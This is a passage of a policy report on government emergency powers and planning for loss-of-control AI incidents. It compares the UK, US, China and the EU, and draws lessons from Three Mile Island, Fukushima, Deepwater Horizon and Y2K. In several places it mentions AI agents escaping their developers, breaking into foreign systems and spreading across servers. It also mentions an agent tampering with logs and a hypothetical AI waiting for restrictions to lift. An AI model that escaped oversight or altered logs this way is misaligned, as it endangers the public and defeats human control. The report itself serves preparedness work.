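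The manual says decisions should be made at the lowest appropriate level. This works for a flood, but a local council has no means of finding a copy of a model on rented servers. In an AI emergency, central government would therefore probably have to lead the technical work from the first hour, while local services dealt with effects such as a hospital losing its network, much as they would in any other disruption.

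The legal definition of an emergency covers events that cause or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to national security. According to the manual, this includes situations where the damage has not yet occurred, which allows early action. An escaped model that had hurt nobody could qualify if officials had grounds to expect serious damage.

It is less clear who would lead. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of risks that the government prepares for, would include loss-of-control scenarios. The written answer from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI risk register included these scenarios, and that the 2025 National Risk Register referred to AI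 as a chronic risk.

Labelling a risk as chronic affects how people prepare for it. The government uses the scenarios in the national register to guide emergency planning, whereas its analysis of chronic risks covers medium- and long-term challenges. A hospital that plans from the register is therefore unlikely to rehearse suddenly losing its network to an AI system, although it may rehearse a cyberattack with similar effects.

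The entry in the government's register makes the technology department the natural lead, but does not appoint it. A separate government document assigns lead departments to types of emergency, and it should list loss of control separately. The department has the expertise because it houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But it is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, which could make it reluctant to order a shutdown. The institute is a research body and has no power to give companies orders.

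### The United States: a task force beside an emergency system

The United States has an established system for disasters and a new body for AI, but it is not clear how the two would work together. The Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates federal help once the president declares a disaster. Under a directive that President Obama issued in 2016, the FBI investigates cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. This division would suit a break-in by an AI agent quite well, but it doesn't make any of the three agencies responsible for deciding whether to switch off the model behind the agent.

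The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force set up in October, answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. None of the four runs the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the disaster agency and the main civilian cyber agency.

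*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael's job is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems at AI companies. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, and 120 days from then is 12 February 2027. The 1 February date is counted from Trump's announcement. Either date could slip. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a blog post that relays Politico's account of the charter, mentions an option to extend.

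The force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification, but the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. In the opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator and that its recommendations would need enforceable measures behind them. They also note that the Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year and its British counterpart almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

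In an emergency, the force's access to the president could still save hours, because only he can declare a national emergency. Developers should list the force in their plans as a contact alongside the FBI and the cyber agency, but they should not assume it would direct the response.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force organises the department's AI cases, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its founding memorandum is about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law. An agent that escapes without anyone intending it fits none of these categories well, unless prosecutors decide the developer broke the law by letting it escape.

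### China and the European Union

China's emergency system is called "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is the set of written emergency plans at each level of government, and the three systems are the institutions, working procedures and laws that support them. The framework divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. It also grades most emergencies on four levels, and more serious ones pass to higher levels of government.

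The national plan of February 2025 brought AI security incidents into China's emergency response framework, so there is a chain of command for responding to them. However, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. It proposed that developers fill the gap with safety policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

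Lee and Hedlin see a similar weakness in supervision. China's internet regulator now requires safety tests and protection against loss of control, and the government has broad authority over technology companies. But several ministries share oversight, and China has no central AI safety agency comparable to the American or British one. In an emergency the leadership could presumably override these divisions, but only after hearing about the problem from whichever agency noticed it.

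In the European Union, member states direct emergency responses, and the European Commission supervises the most capable models through its AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are a market regulator's powers, much better suited to a model found to be dangerous after its release than to an attack that spreads overnight.

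### Which existing powers could reach a data centre or a model

Most emergency laws predate today's AI systems, so officials would have to argue that provisions written for other purposes cover a data centre or a model.

| Law | What it allows | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Emergency regulations that can requisition property or ban activities | The danger must threaten the UK, and ministers must show that other laws may be too slow or too weak |
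| UK Communications Act 2003 | Suspending a communications network or service to protect the public | A company that rents out computers may not be providing either |
| US Communications Act of 1934 | Closing facilities for communication by wire | Requires war or a threat of war |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
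| US Federal Power Act | Emergency orders to grid operators | Covers malicious electronic attacks, so an accident may not count; the purpose must be to protect the grid |
| EU AI Act | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Excludes most testing before release; cannot recall downloaded copies |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Closing premises and restricting the use of equipment | Does not reach servers abroad |

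The British emergency regulations have the widest reach, but ministers could use them against an agent only if it threatened serious damage in the UK. If an agent in a British data centre were disabling hospitals in Australia and nowhere else, and posed no such threat to the UK, ministers would have to rely on the data centre's cooperation or on the criminal law.

American presidents have weaker powers over an American company's model running in the United States. The export controls that the administration used against Anthropic would be harder to apply to a model that had never left its developer's test environment. A state governor might have clearer power over a data centre than the president does, though only inside that state. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life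 or property, and then let the governor commandeer private property.

Cooperation will often make legal force unnecessary. A developer whose agents have escaped normally wants them stopped, and a cloud provider can usually suspend a customer under its contract. Legal powers matter when a company refuses, when nobody can reach the customer, or when a provider fears that its other customers will sue. In those cases, a court can block the use of a doubtful power while the government still needs it. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not authorised it. The government had to hand the mills back, and the strike went ahead.

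### Authority in advance and limits on it

The Truman case is a reason to settle legal powers beforehand. Officials who are unsure of their authority tend to wait for legal advice, and a company cannot rehearse a shutdown properly until the rules are settled.

The Cato Institute accepts that an AI emergency could in rare cases justify emergency powers, but worries that fear of catastrophe will lead officials to claim them before an emergency exists. It wants legislators to set limits before anyone is tempted to abuse these powers. It writes mainly about state governors, who it says should need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an emergency. Public anxiety or an unexamined warning from a developer should not be enough. The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such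 as 14 days, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. The law should also specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Past emergencies support the worry about duration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the issue had become partisan. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because every president since has renewed it.

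The demand for independent findings is harder to meet. In response to the objection about speed, the institute says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. But in those hours the developer may hold nearly all the evidence. A government that had to wait for a report like the one on the Hugging Face attack, which took 46 days, could not have used its powers in time. An independent body could give an opinion within a day only if it already had access to the developer's logs and staff on duty to read them.

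Where commandeering is excluded, a statute should expressly permit orders to disconnect some of a data centre's machines. Such an order is less intrusive than taking over the data centre, but a lawyer could argue that it amounts to the same thing.

One way to make orders both fast and limited is to require more evidence for longer ones. The stages below are an example.

| Length of the order | Who may give it | Evidence required | What it may cover |
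|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 72 hours | Duty official in the lead department | A written warning from the developer, a victim or the technical body | Named models, accounts and machines |
| Up to 14 days | Minister, president or governor | A finding by a technical body independent of the developer | The same, plus named data centres and network connections |
| Longer | The legislature, by a vote | New evidence for each renewal | Whatever the vote specifies |

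The first stage would allow some false alarms, and 72 hours without a model can cost its customers a lot of money. Compensation for orders that prove unnecessary would make officials a little more careful and companies more willing to comply. An official could avoid the later stages by issuing a new 72-hour order every three days, so the law would have to forbid a second order on the same evidence.

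Whoever informs the public should be able to do so without the internet, for example by radio. They should not give a detailed timetable for reconnecting the network, because it could help the AI. The hypothetical AI system Gruetzemacher describes waits for news that the restrictions are about to end.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

AI agents can reach computers in another country within seconds, and the government there may mistake an accident for an attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed in parallel statements to set up a channel for AI incidents. The statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Both also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super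 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

The channel seems to have been slow to take shape. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the two countries as establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the talks, China promised closer cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

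Bessent described a different result after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. A duty officer can make little use of an understanding that exists only in one official's account, or of the incident channel until its rules are written down.

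Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises the two details that matter most: what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder problem. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one country, it is unclear how the other government could show that it was not attacking deliberately.

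A phone call alone would not show that AI agents had attacked without a government's orders, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The caller could offer evidence that would weaken a deliberate attack, such as the addresses the agents are using, the credentials they have stolen, and a time at which the developer will stop them. If the activity then ends on schedule, the explanation becomes more believable. A state could still use the call to excuse a deliberate attack, but it would have to give up the attack to do so.

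A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that neither Washington nor Beijing reliably receives the information it would need to pass on. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese health portal on the day they entered the Australian one, Washington could not have warned Beijing before August, when OpenAI found out.

A hotline also has to be in use before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking. What happened in February 2023 supports their argument. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the defence ministers, and said that China declined. Military contacts have improved since then. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation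 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Until the AI channel works, these military contacts may be the quickest way to pass a warning, but using them may make an accident look more like a military matter.

### What the nuclear and health treaties offer

Two existing agreements oblige states to report emergencies that could spread across their borders. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had said nothing about the disaster in public for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The International Health Regulations of 2005 followed the SARS epidemic, which China had at first concealed.

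| | Nuclear convention, 1986 | Health regulations, 2005 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states must report | A release that could matter for radiation safety in another state | Events that may become an international health emergency | "Incidents", with no published definition |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | "Promptly", in Bessent's description |
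| Recipient | States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency | World Health Organization (WHO) | The other government |
| If a state stays silent | Affected states may ask for information | WHO may follow up outside reports and ask for a reply within 24 hours | No published rule |
| Penalty | None | None | None announced |

The health regulations have the better trigger. Officials must notify WHO if an event meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. An AI version could use four others: the system is still running, it has reached computers abroad, copies may exist there, and another government could mistake its actions for an attack. The Medicare case would have met this test as soon as anyone applied it, because the agents had entered a foreign government's portal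 and Australia could have taken them for hostile hackers.

Compliance with both agreements has been uneven. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no state reported a release. Scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak plant was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm people, so a state could argue that it had no duty to report the release. The treaty largely leaves that judgement to the state where the release happened, which also has the most reason to conceal it.

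WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice that Wuhan's health authority had posted online. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the 24 hours allowed. The rule on outside reports still helped, because it let WHO ask questions without waiting for a formal notification. A channel for AI incidents should have the same rule, because victims may notice an attack well before the developer's government does.

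States also have reason to fear what will happen if they report an incident. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported an escaped model might face demands to halt its developers' work or open their files. The incentive to keep quiet is probably stronger for AI than for radiation, because radiation can often be traced to its source, while an AI agent on rented servers may leave nothing that identifies the country it came from. States could reduce this fear by agreeing to use warnings only to protect their own systems. Nobody could enforce such an agreement, but a state that broke it could expect to receive fewer warnings.

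The channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Until a wider agreement exists, other governments can use the contact points that members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime each staff day and night. The United States, Britain and Australia are members, but China is not. The contact points exist to help criminal investigations, so each country would have to arrange for its own to pass AI warnings to the officials who can act.

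## How emergency plans for nuclear plants and oil spills have performed

No government has yet had to use a plan for loss of control of AI, so evidence on how such plans perform has to come from other industries. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil wells have written emergency plans for decades, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Deepwater Horizon in 2010 and Fukushima in 2011 showed how useful those plans were.

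### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and mistakes by staff caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped and the accident injured nobody, but the emergency response was confused. The authorities drew up plans to evacuate nearby residents only after the accident had begun. They advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. This advice applied to about 5,000 people, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, but about 144,000 people left.

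The higher figure comes from a telephone survey of roughly 1,500 households for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Budnitz (1980) reported in *Research Information Letter # 82* that 39 per cent of people living within 15 miles had left, travelling 100 miles on average and staying away for five days. Nobody had formally declared an emergency, so public safety officials were unsure who was responsible for what. Residents had to decide for themselves based on conflicting reports.

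Regulators already knew that planning was weak. Federal guidance set out two planning zones around each nuclear plant in December 1978, three months before the accident, but the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not make them part of emergency planning until 1980. Within about 10 miles, the main danger is breathing contaminated air, so authorities plan to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food and water, and the first step may be to bring cows in from pasture.

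The NRC also requires operators to classify an emergency by the condition of the plant. The table summarises the four classes in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*. The "guide levels" are the radiation doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises authorities to protect the public.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
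| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be declining | None that calls for action outside the plant, unless things get worse |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so | A small fraction of the guide levels |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Above the guide levels only near the site boundary |
| General Emergency | The core is badly damaged or melting, or soon will be, and the containment may fail | Above the guide levels beyond the immediate site |

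Because the emergency class depends on instrument readings inside the plant, operators can act before any radiation reaches the public. The operator recommends what to do, and state or local officials decide. In a General Emergency, officials usually evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind, and tell everyone else in the 10-mile zone to stay indoors. The AI severity levels proposed earlier also use observable conditions, so that people can act before harm occurs.

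Each operator must rehearse its plan with state and local officials at least every two years. The NRC inspects the exercise, FEMA evaluates it, and the NRC publishes how the plant performed. The NRC says one exercise in every eight-year cycle must simulate a hostile attack. The two agencies judge plans against the same written standards, now in their *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019). The NRC cannot license a plant without "reasonable assurance" that the operator and the authorities can and will protect the public, and it can shut down a plant that no longer meets this test.

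The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since, so nobody knows how well the system would cope with one. *Emergency Preparedness*, a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, provides some indirect evidence. In it, numerous FEMA and local officials said that the nuclear programme's planning and exercises had made participating counties much better prepared for hurricanes and other emergencies. However, these officials ran the programme or took part in it, and the auditors did not compare the counties' results with those of counties outside it.

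The GAO also asked the NRC to study how people beyond the 10-mile zone would react, because traffic from a "shadow evacuation" could block the roads for people closer to the plant. The NRC disagreed (NRC, 2013), citing its studies of real American evacuations of more than 1,000 people, and the GAO closed the recommendation even though the NRC had not acted on it. The NRC's evidence comes mostly from hazards such as storms and chemical spills, and people may fear radiation more. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nearly 30 times as many people left as the authorities had advised to leave. Exercises for officials can't test how the public would react, because residents don't normally take part.

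### What failed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the reactors lost their cooling. Japan had many of the features that the United States introduced after 1979. A law set the conditions for declaring a nuclear emergency, a local emergency centre stood about five kilometres from the plant, and the government held annual drills. At 16:45 the plant's owner reported that the legal conditions had been met, but the government took more than two hours to declare an emergency.

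Part of the trouble at Fukushima was that, under Japanese safety guidance, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, on the assumption that engineers would soon restore power. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) found that when the blackout lasted, plant staff lacked adequate procedures and training for managing reactors without power.

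The local emergency centre had a similar weakness. Responders there lost most of their communications and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, although another ministry had recommended them two years earlier. They abandoned the building on 15 March. The government inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011) describes these failures.

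Warnings reached residents late. According to the parliamentary inquiry (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*), only about a fifth of the people in the town next to the plant knew of the accident when, at 21:23 on the first evening, the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. By 18:25 the next day the government had extended the zone to 10 and then 20 kilometres, so some families had to move several times.

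Some Fukushima evacuees moved into the path of the radiation. Japan's SPEEDI computer system was designed to predict where a release would go, but the blackout had cut off the data it needed from the plant. Officials could still have used it to forecast the plume's direction from an assumed release. They did not give those forecasts to residents in time. The government's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, concluded that the forecasts could have helped people choose better routes. In its recommendations, it also criticised the radiation monitoring and evacuation instructions for lack of consideration for the victims.

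### Deaths from the evacuation

At the peak, 160,000 people were living away from their homes. Direct exposure to radiation killed nobody, but Fukushima Prefecture had recorded 2,301 disaster-related deaths by March 2020, according to a ten-year review of the Fukushima nuclear accident (International House of Japan, 2026). These are indirect deaths, such as those of people who fell ill in a shelter. They include people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami alone, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all 2,301. It probably caused a large share, since neighbouring Miyagi Prefecture lost far more people to the tsunami but recorded fewer than half as many related deaths.

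Frail people were in the most danger. The parliamentary inquiry counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients and residents from hospitals and care homes near the plant. A longer study followed 1,215 elderly people in care facilities until 2013. Those who were evacuated had 3.37 times the mortality risk of those who were not, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.66 to 6.81, according to *Public health after a nuclear disaster*. The study was observational, so differences in health or care between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

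Another study compared the evacuation with the alternatives for 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* measures both dangers in days of lost life expectancy:

- The rapid evacuation of March 2011 cost the residents about 11,000 person-days, or 58 days each on average.
- If everyone had stayed and received 100 millisieverts, the top of the range that international guidance allows in an emergency, radiation would have cost residents and staff 5,800 person-days, or about 15 days each.
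- At 20 millisieverts, radiation would have cost them 1,100 person-days.
- If they had waited until June for a carefully prepared evacuation, the radiation received in the meantime would have cost them 27 person-days.

The last scenario is the most useful to a planner because it separates the decision to move people from the decision to rush. But it includes only the radiation risk, and moving frail people carries some danger however well staff prepare. Waiting would also have required food, medicine and staff inside a zone that suppliers were afraid to enter, so a plan for such homes has to provide for these in advance.

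### Whether people should have moved at all

A stronger argument is that most of the relocation did more harm than good, even for healthy people. *Comparative risk assessment of non-communicable diseases by evacuation scenario* starts from the international consensus that public doses in Fukushima were generally low and physical health effects very unlikely. One review, *A message to Fukushima*, goes further and blames more than 1,600 deaths on the government's choice of 1 millisievert a year as the public limit, arguing that it made people afraid of harmless doses. This overstates the limit's role, because the first evacuations were based on distance from the plant and later ones on a dose of 20 millisieverts a year, with 1 as the long-term goal.

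Philip Thomas, an engineer at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues made a more exact case in 2017 using a ratio called the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it would be worth spending. They assume that quality of life depends on both income and life expectancy, and set the maximum at the payment where the lost income exactly cancels the benefit of living longer. If J is above 1, the measure costs more than the extra life is worth by this standard.

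For Fukushima, they estimated that people in the worst-affected towns would have lost roughly three months of life expectancy or less by staying, and concluded that radiation did not justify any long-term relocation. The deaths described above strengthen the case against relocation, but the calculation does not depend on them.

There are several objections to the calculation by Thomas and his colleagues. It used doses that scientists worked out afterwards, but on the first night nobody knew how much radiation would escape. An early evacuation could therefore be a sensible precaution even if keeping people away for years was not. The calculation also averages over people whose risks differ. *Radiation-Driven Migration* cites a World Health Organization estimate that the lifetime risk of some cancers might be somewhat higher for certain age and sex groups in the most affected areas, and children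 have more to lose from staying than their grandparents do. Finally, the method puts a price on life expectancy, and a family may reasonably refuse to bring up a child on contaminated land even if the method values the life expectancy lost at less than the cost of moving.

The first reply is convincing for the early days but gets weaker as measurements come in, and it does not justify moving a bedridden patient by bus without a nurse. International radiation guidance requires any protective action to do more good than harm. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* argues that officials need a clear policy on vulnerable people before an accident, because they will have no time to weigh the arguments during one. The same applies to an order to shut down a hospital's network to contain an AI system.

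### Deepwater Horizon: an approved plan that nobody had checked

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from the well until 15 July. BP had a 582-page spill plan for the Gulf, dated June 2009, and a 52-page plan for the rig. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved the Gulf plan.

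An Associated Press analysis in The Christian Science Monitor, *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, found that BP's plan included walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live anywhere near it. The wildlife expert BP named was a professor who had died in 2005, and the phone numbers it gave for other specialists were wrong or disconnected. A web address in the plan led to a Japanese home shopping site, according to Mother Jones (2010).

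Those mistakes did not make the spill worse, but they suggest that nobody at BP or the agency had read the plan carefully. A more important problem was BP's claim that responders could remove about 20 million gallons of oil from the water each day. The government later estimated that skimming and burning removed about 16 million gallons during the entire response. The plan also contained nothing on how to deal with a deepwater blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by PEER, a group that represents public employees.

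Staff of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that BP's only tested way to stop such a blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes them saying the government was just as unprepared to supervise the work. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts, one of whom compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

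The regulator's weakness had developed over many years. ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers, notes in its summary of the findings of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the agency's funding stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically. The agency also collected the government's income from drilling, which gave it a reason to keep approving projects. Congressional investigators found that four other large oil companies had filed spill response plans almost identical to BP's. Some of these plans mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission recommended that other agencies with relevant expertise, including the Coast Guard, also review such plans.

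By mid-July, the response involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels, and engineers developed new ways of capping the well while the oil was flowing. Much of the planning was based on the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, but Thad Allen, the U.S. Coast Guard admiral who directed the response, said the event was more like Apollo 13, the moon mission whose engineers had to improvise a rescue in space.

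### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like BP's a decade earlier. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. The town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Clarke told a former oil worker that the plans he had been studying read like "fantasy documents", and the phrase became the central idea of his book.

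Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), argues that organisations write emergency plans for disasters they have never experienced, including nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. In his view, these plans have no chance of working, but they lead the public, and the organisations themselves, to believe that somebody is in control. Lacking experience, planners compare the disaster with something familiar. For example, they may treat the evacuation around a reactor as if it were a hurricane evacuation, although people may behave quite differently in a reactor accident.

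Clarke and Perrow give the example of Shoreham, a nuclear plant near New York that needed an evacuation plan to get its licence and never went into commercial service. They argue that unrealistic plans are used to justify risky technology, and that they also make it harder for organisations to learn, because an organisation that believes its plan has no reason to look for gaps in it.

BP's plan fits this description closely. It served to satisfy a regulator, promised far more than anyone could deliver, and relied on experience of tanker spills. Fukushima fits less well. Japan had the buildings, equipment and trained staff, but they could handle only a mild accident, in which electricity remained available and engineers quickly regained control. Preparations with this weakness are more dangerous than an obviously bad plan because drills seem to confirm that they work.

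Other cases count against Clarke's broader claim. The American system for oil spills, which Congress established in 1990, had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*. The Coast Guard was assessing a system it helps to run, but if that many spills were mishandled every year, people would probably notice. US nuclear plans exist partly to satisfy a licensing rule and reassure the public, yet they have also produced trained staff and evaluated exercises. A plan can therefore serve a symbolic purpose and still be useful in practice. Oil companies lacked equipment for capping deepwater wells in 2010 but built and stored it afterwards, so they could have had it earlier.

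A planner can use Clarke's idea as a test without accepting that every plan for a rare disaster is a fantasy. For each capability in the plan, someone should be able to say when staff last used it, what it achieved and who outside the organisation observed it. BP could not have done this for its claimed capacity to recover 20 million gallons of oil a day.

### Which features seem to matter

Fixed criteria appear to help. At Three Mile Island, the lack of a formal declaration left officials unsure of their roles, and the four emergency classes address that problem. But Japan also had fixed criteria, and its government still hesitated after conditions at the plant met them. Criteria work only if the person who must act on them is available and has accepted beforehand that no further discussion is needed.

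The value of independent review depends on the reviewers. BP's plan had passed a review by an understaffed agency that seems to have checked mainly that the document existed. For nuclear plants, FEMA and NRC staff watch people carry out the plan, which would quickly reveal that a listed expert had died or a phone number no longer worked. But GAO reported in the 1980s that FEMA could only encourage other agencies and the states to take part, not direct them to.

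The strongest evidence supports practising under realistic conditions. Responders to ordinary oil spills get such practice constantly because spills are so common. Japanese officials practised for accidents much milder than the one they faced. The most useful exercises therefore probably remove something the plan relies on, such as power or the emergency centre.

This evidence does not prove that these features make emergency plans work better. There have been only a few severe accidents, in different countries and industries, and nobody can test how a better plan would have performed at Fukushima. Investigators also know the outcome when they identify the causes, and they study failures more than successes. A plan that kept a small accident from growing might leave little trace. The case for these features rests mainly on the details of how each response broke down. Those details are enough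 to justify measures that take little effort, such as checking phone numbers, but not to estimate how many lives a given exercise would save.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear planners can calculate how fast a core heats up without cooling, and radiation readings do not depend on who takes them. Planners for AI have no comparable theory for predicting what an agent will do next from its behaviour so far, and an agent may tamper with the logs that responders rely on. The four nuclear emergency classes are therefore more trustworthy than any severity scale for AI is likely to be soon.

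A reactor also stays in one place, so officials can draw a 10-mile circle around it, put sirens inside and tell residents in advance which road to take. Copies of an AI model could be on servers in several countries, and organisations near those servers might be in no more danger than those on another continent. A planner can still list the systems an agent could reach from its starting point, but that list changes whenever someone grants a new permission.

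A loss of control of AI could also spread faster than a nuclear accident, because software can cross a border in seconds and wind carries radiation more slowly. The difference in speed has been smaller than one might expect in the incidents so far. The Japanese government widened its evacuation zone to 20 kilometres about a day after the tsunami, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took 13 hours to spread across several of its server clusters.

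AI planners have one advantage over nuclear operators, who rarely face a real emergency in which to test their plans. OpenAI alone had more than 100 organisations to warn about its agents in 2026. Most AI incidents are small, as most oil spills are, and each one lets staff use the plan and find out which parts don't work.

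## How plans for software failures and financial crises have performed

Software failures and market crashes can do most of their damage within minutes, which makes them closer in speed to an incident with AI agents than oil spills are. They have also tested measures that an AI readiness plan would rely on, such as automatic stops and rebuilding damaged systems.

### The year 2000 problem

Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, companies and governments feared that computers would fail together on 1 January 2000, so they rewrote software, replaced equipment and tested the results. The United States spent about $100 billion on this work, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range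 from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion.

Organisations also prepared in case some repairs failed. Many kept extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation, and emergency managers in all 50 US states were on duty. The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems, including double billing by some credit card companies and faults in several local emergency phone systems. Staff corrected most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

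People still disagree about whether preparing for the Y2K bug was a success or a waste. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems, yet the country had no serious trouble. Many small businesses did little and fixed faults as they appeared. Quiggin also thought the outcome was predictable. Consultants had forecast that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero.

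That last argument is weaker than it looks. Even with no observed failures, the expected number could, at 95 per cent confidence, have been as high as three in 1999, and therefore five or six in 2000. But that would still have been far from the general collapse that some people predicted.

The Senate committee gave several reasons why countries that started late did well. They could use tools and experience from countries that had started early, and many set their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix. Multinational companies repaired their local facilities. Some failures also went unreported. On an official international website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, thought people were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The CFO's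 *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.

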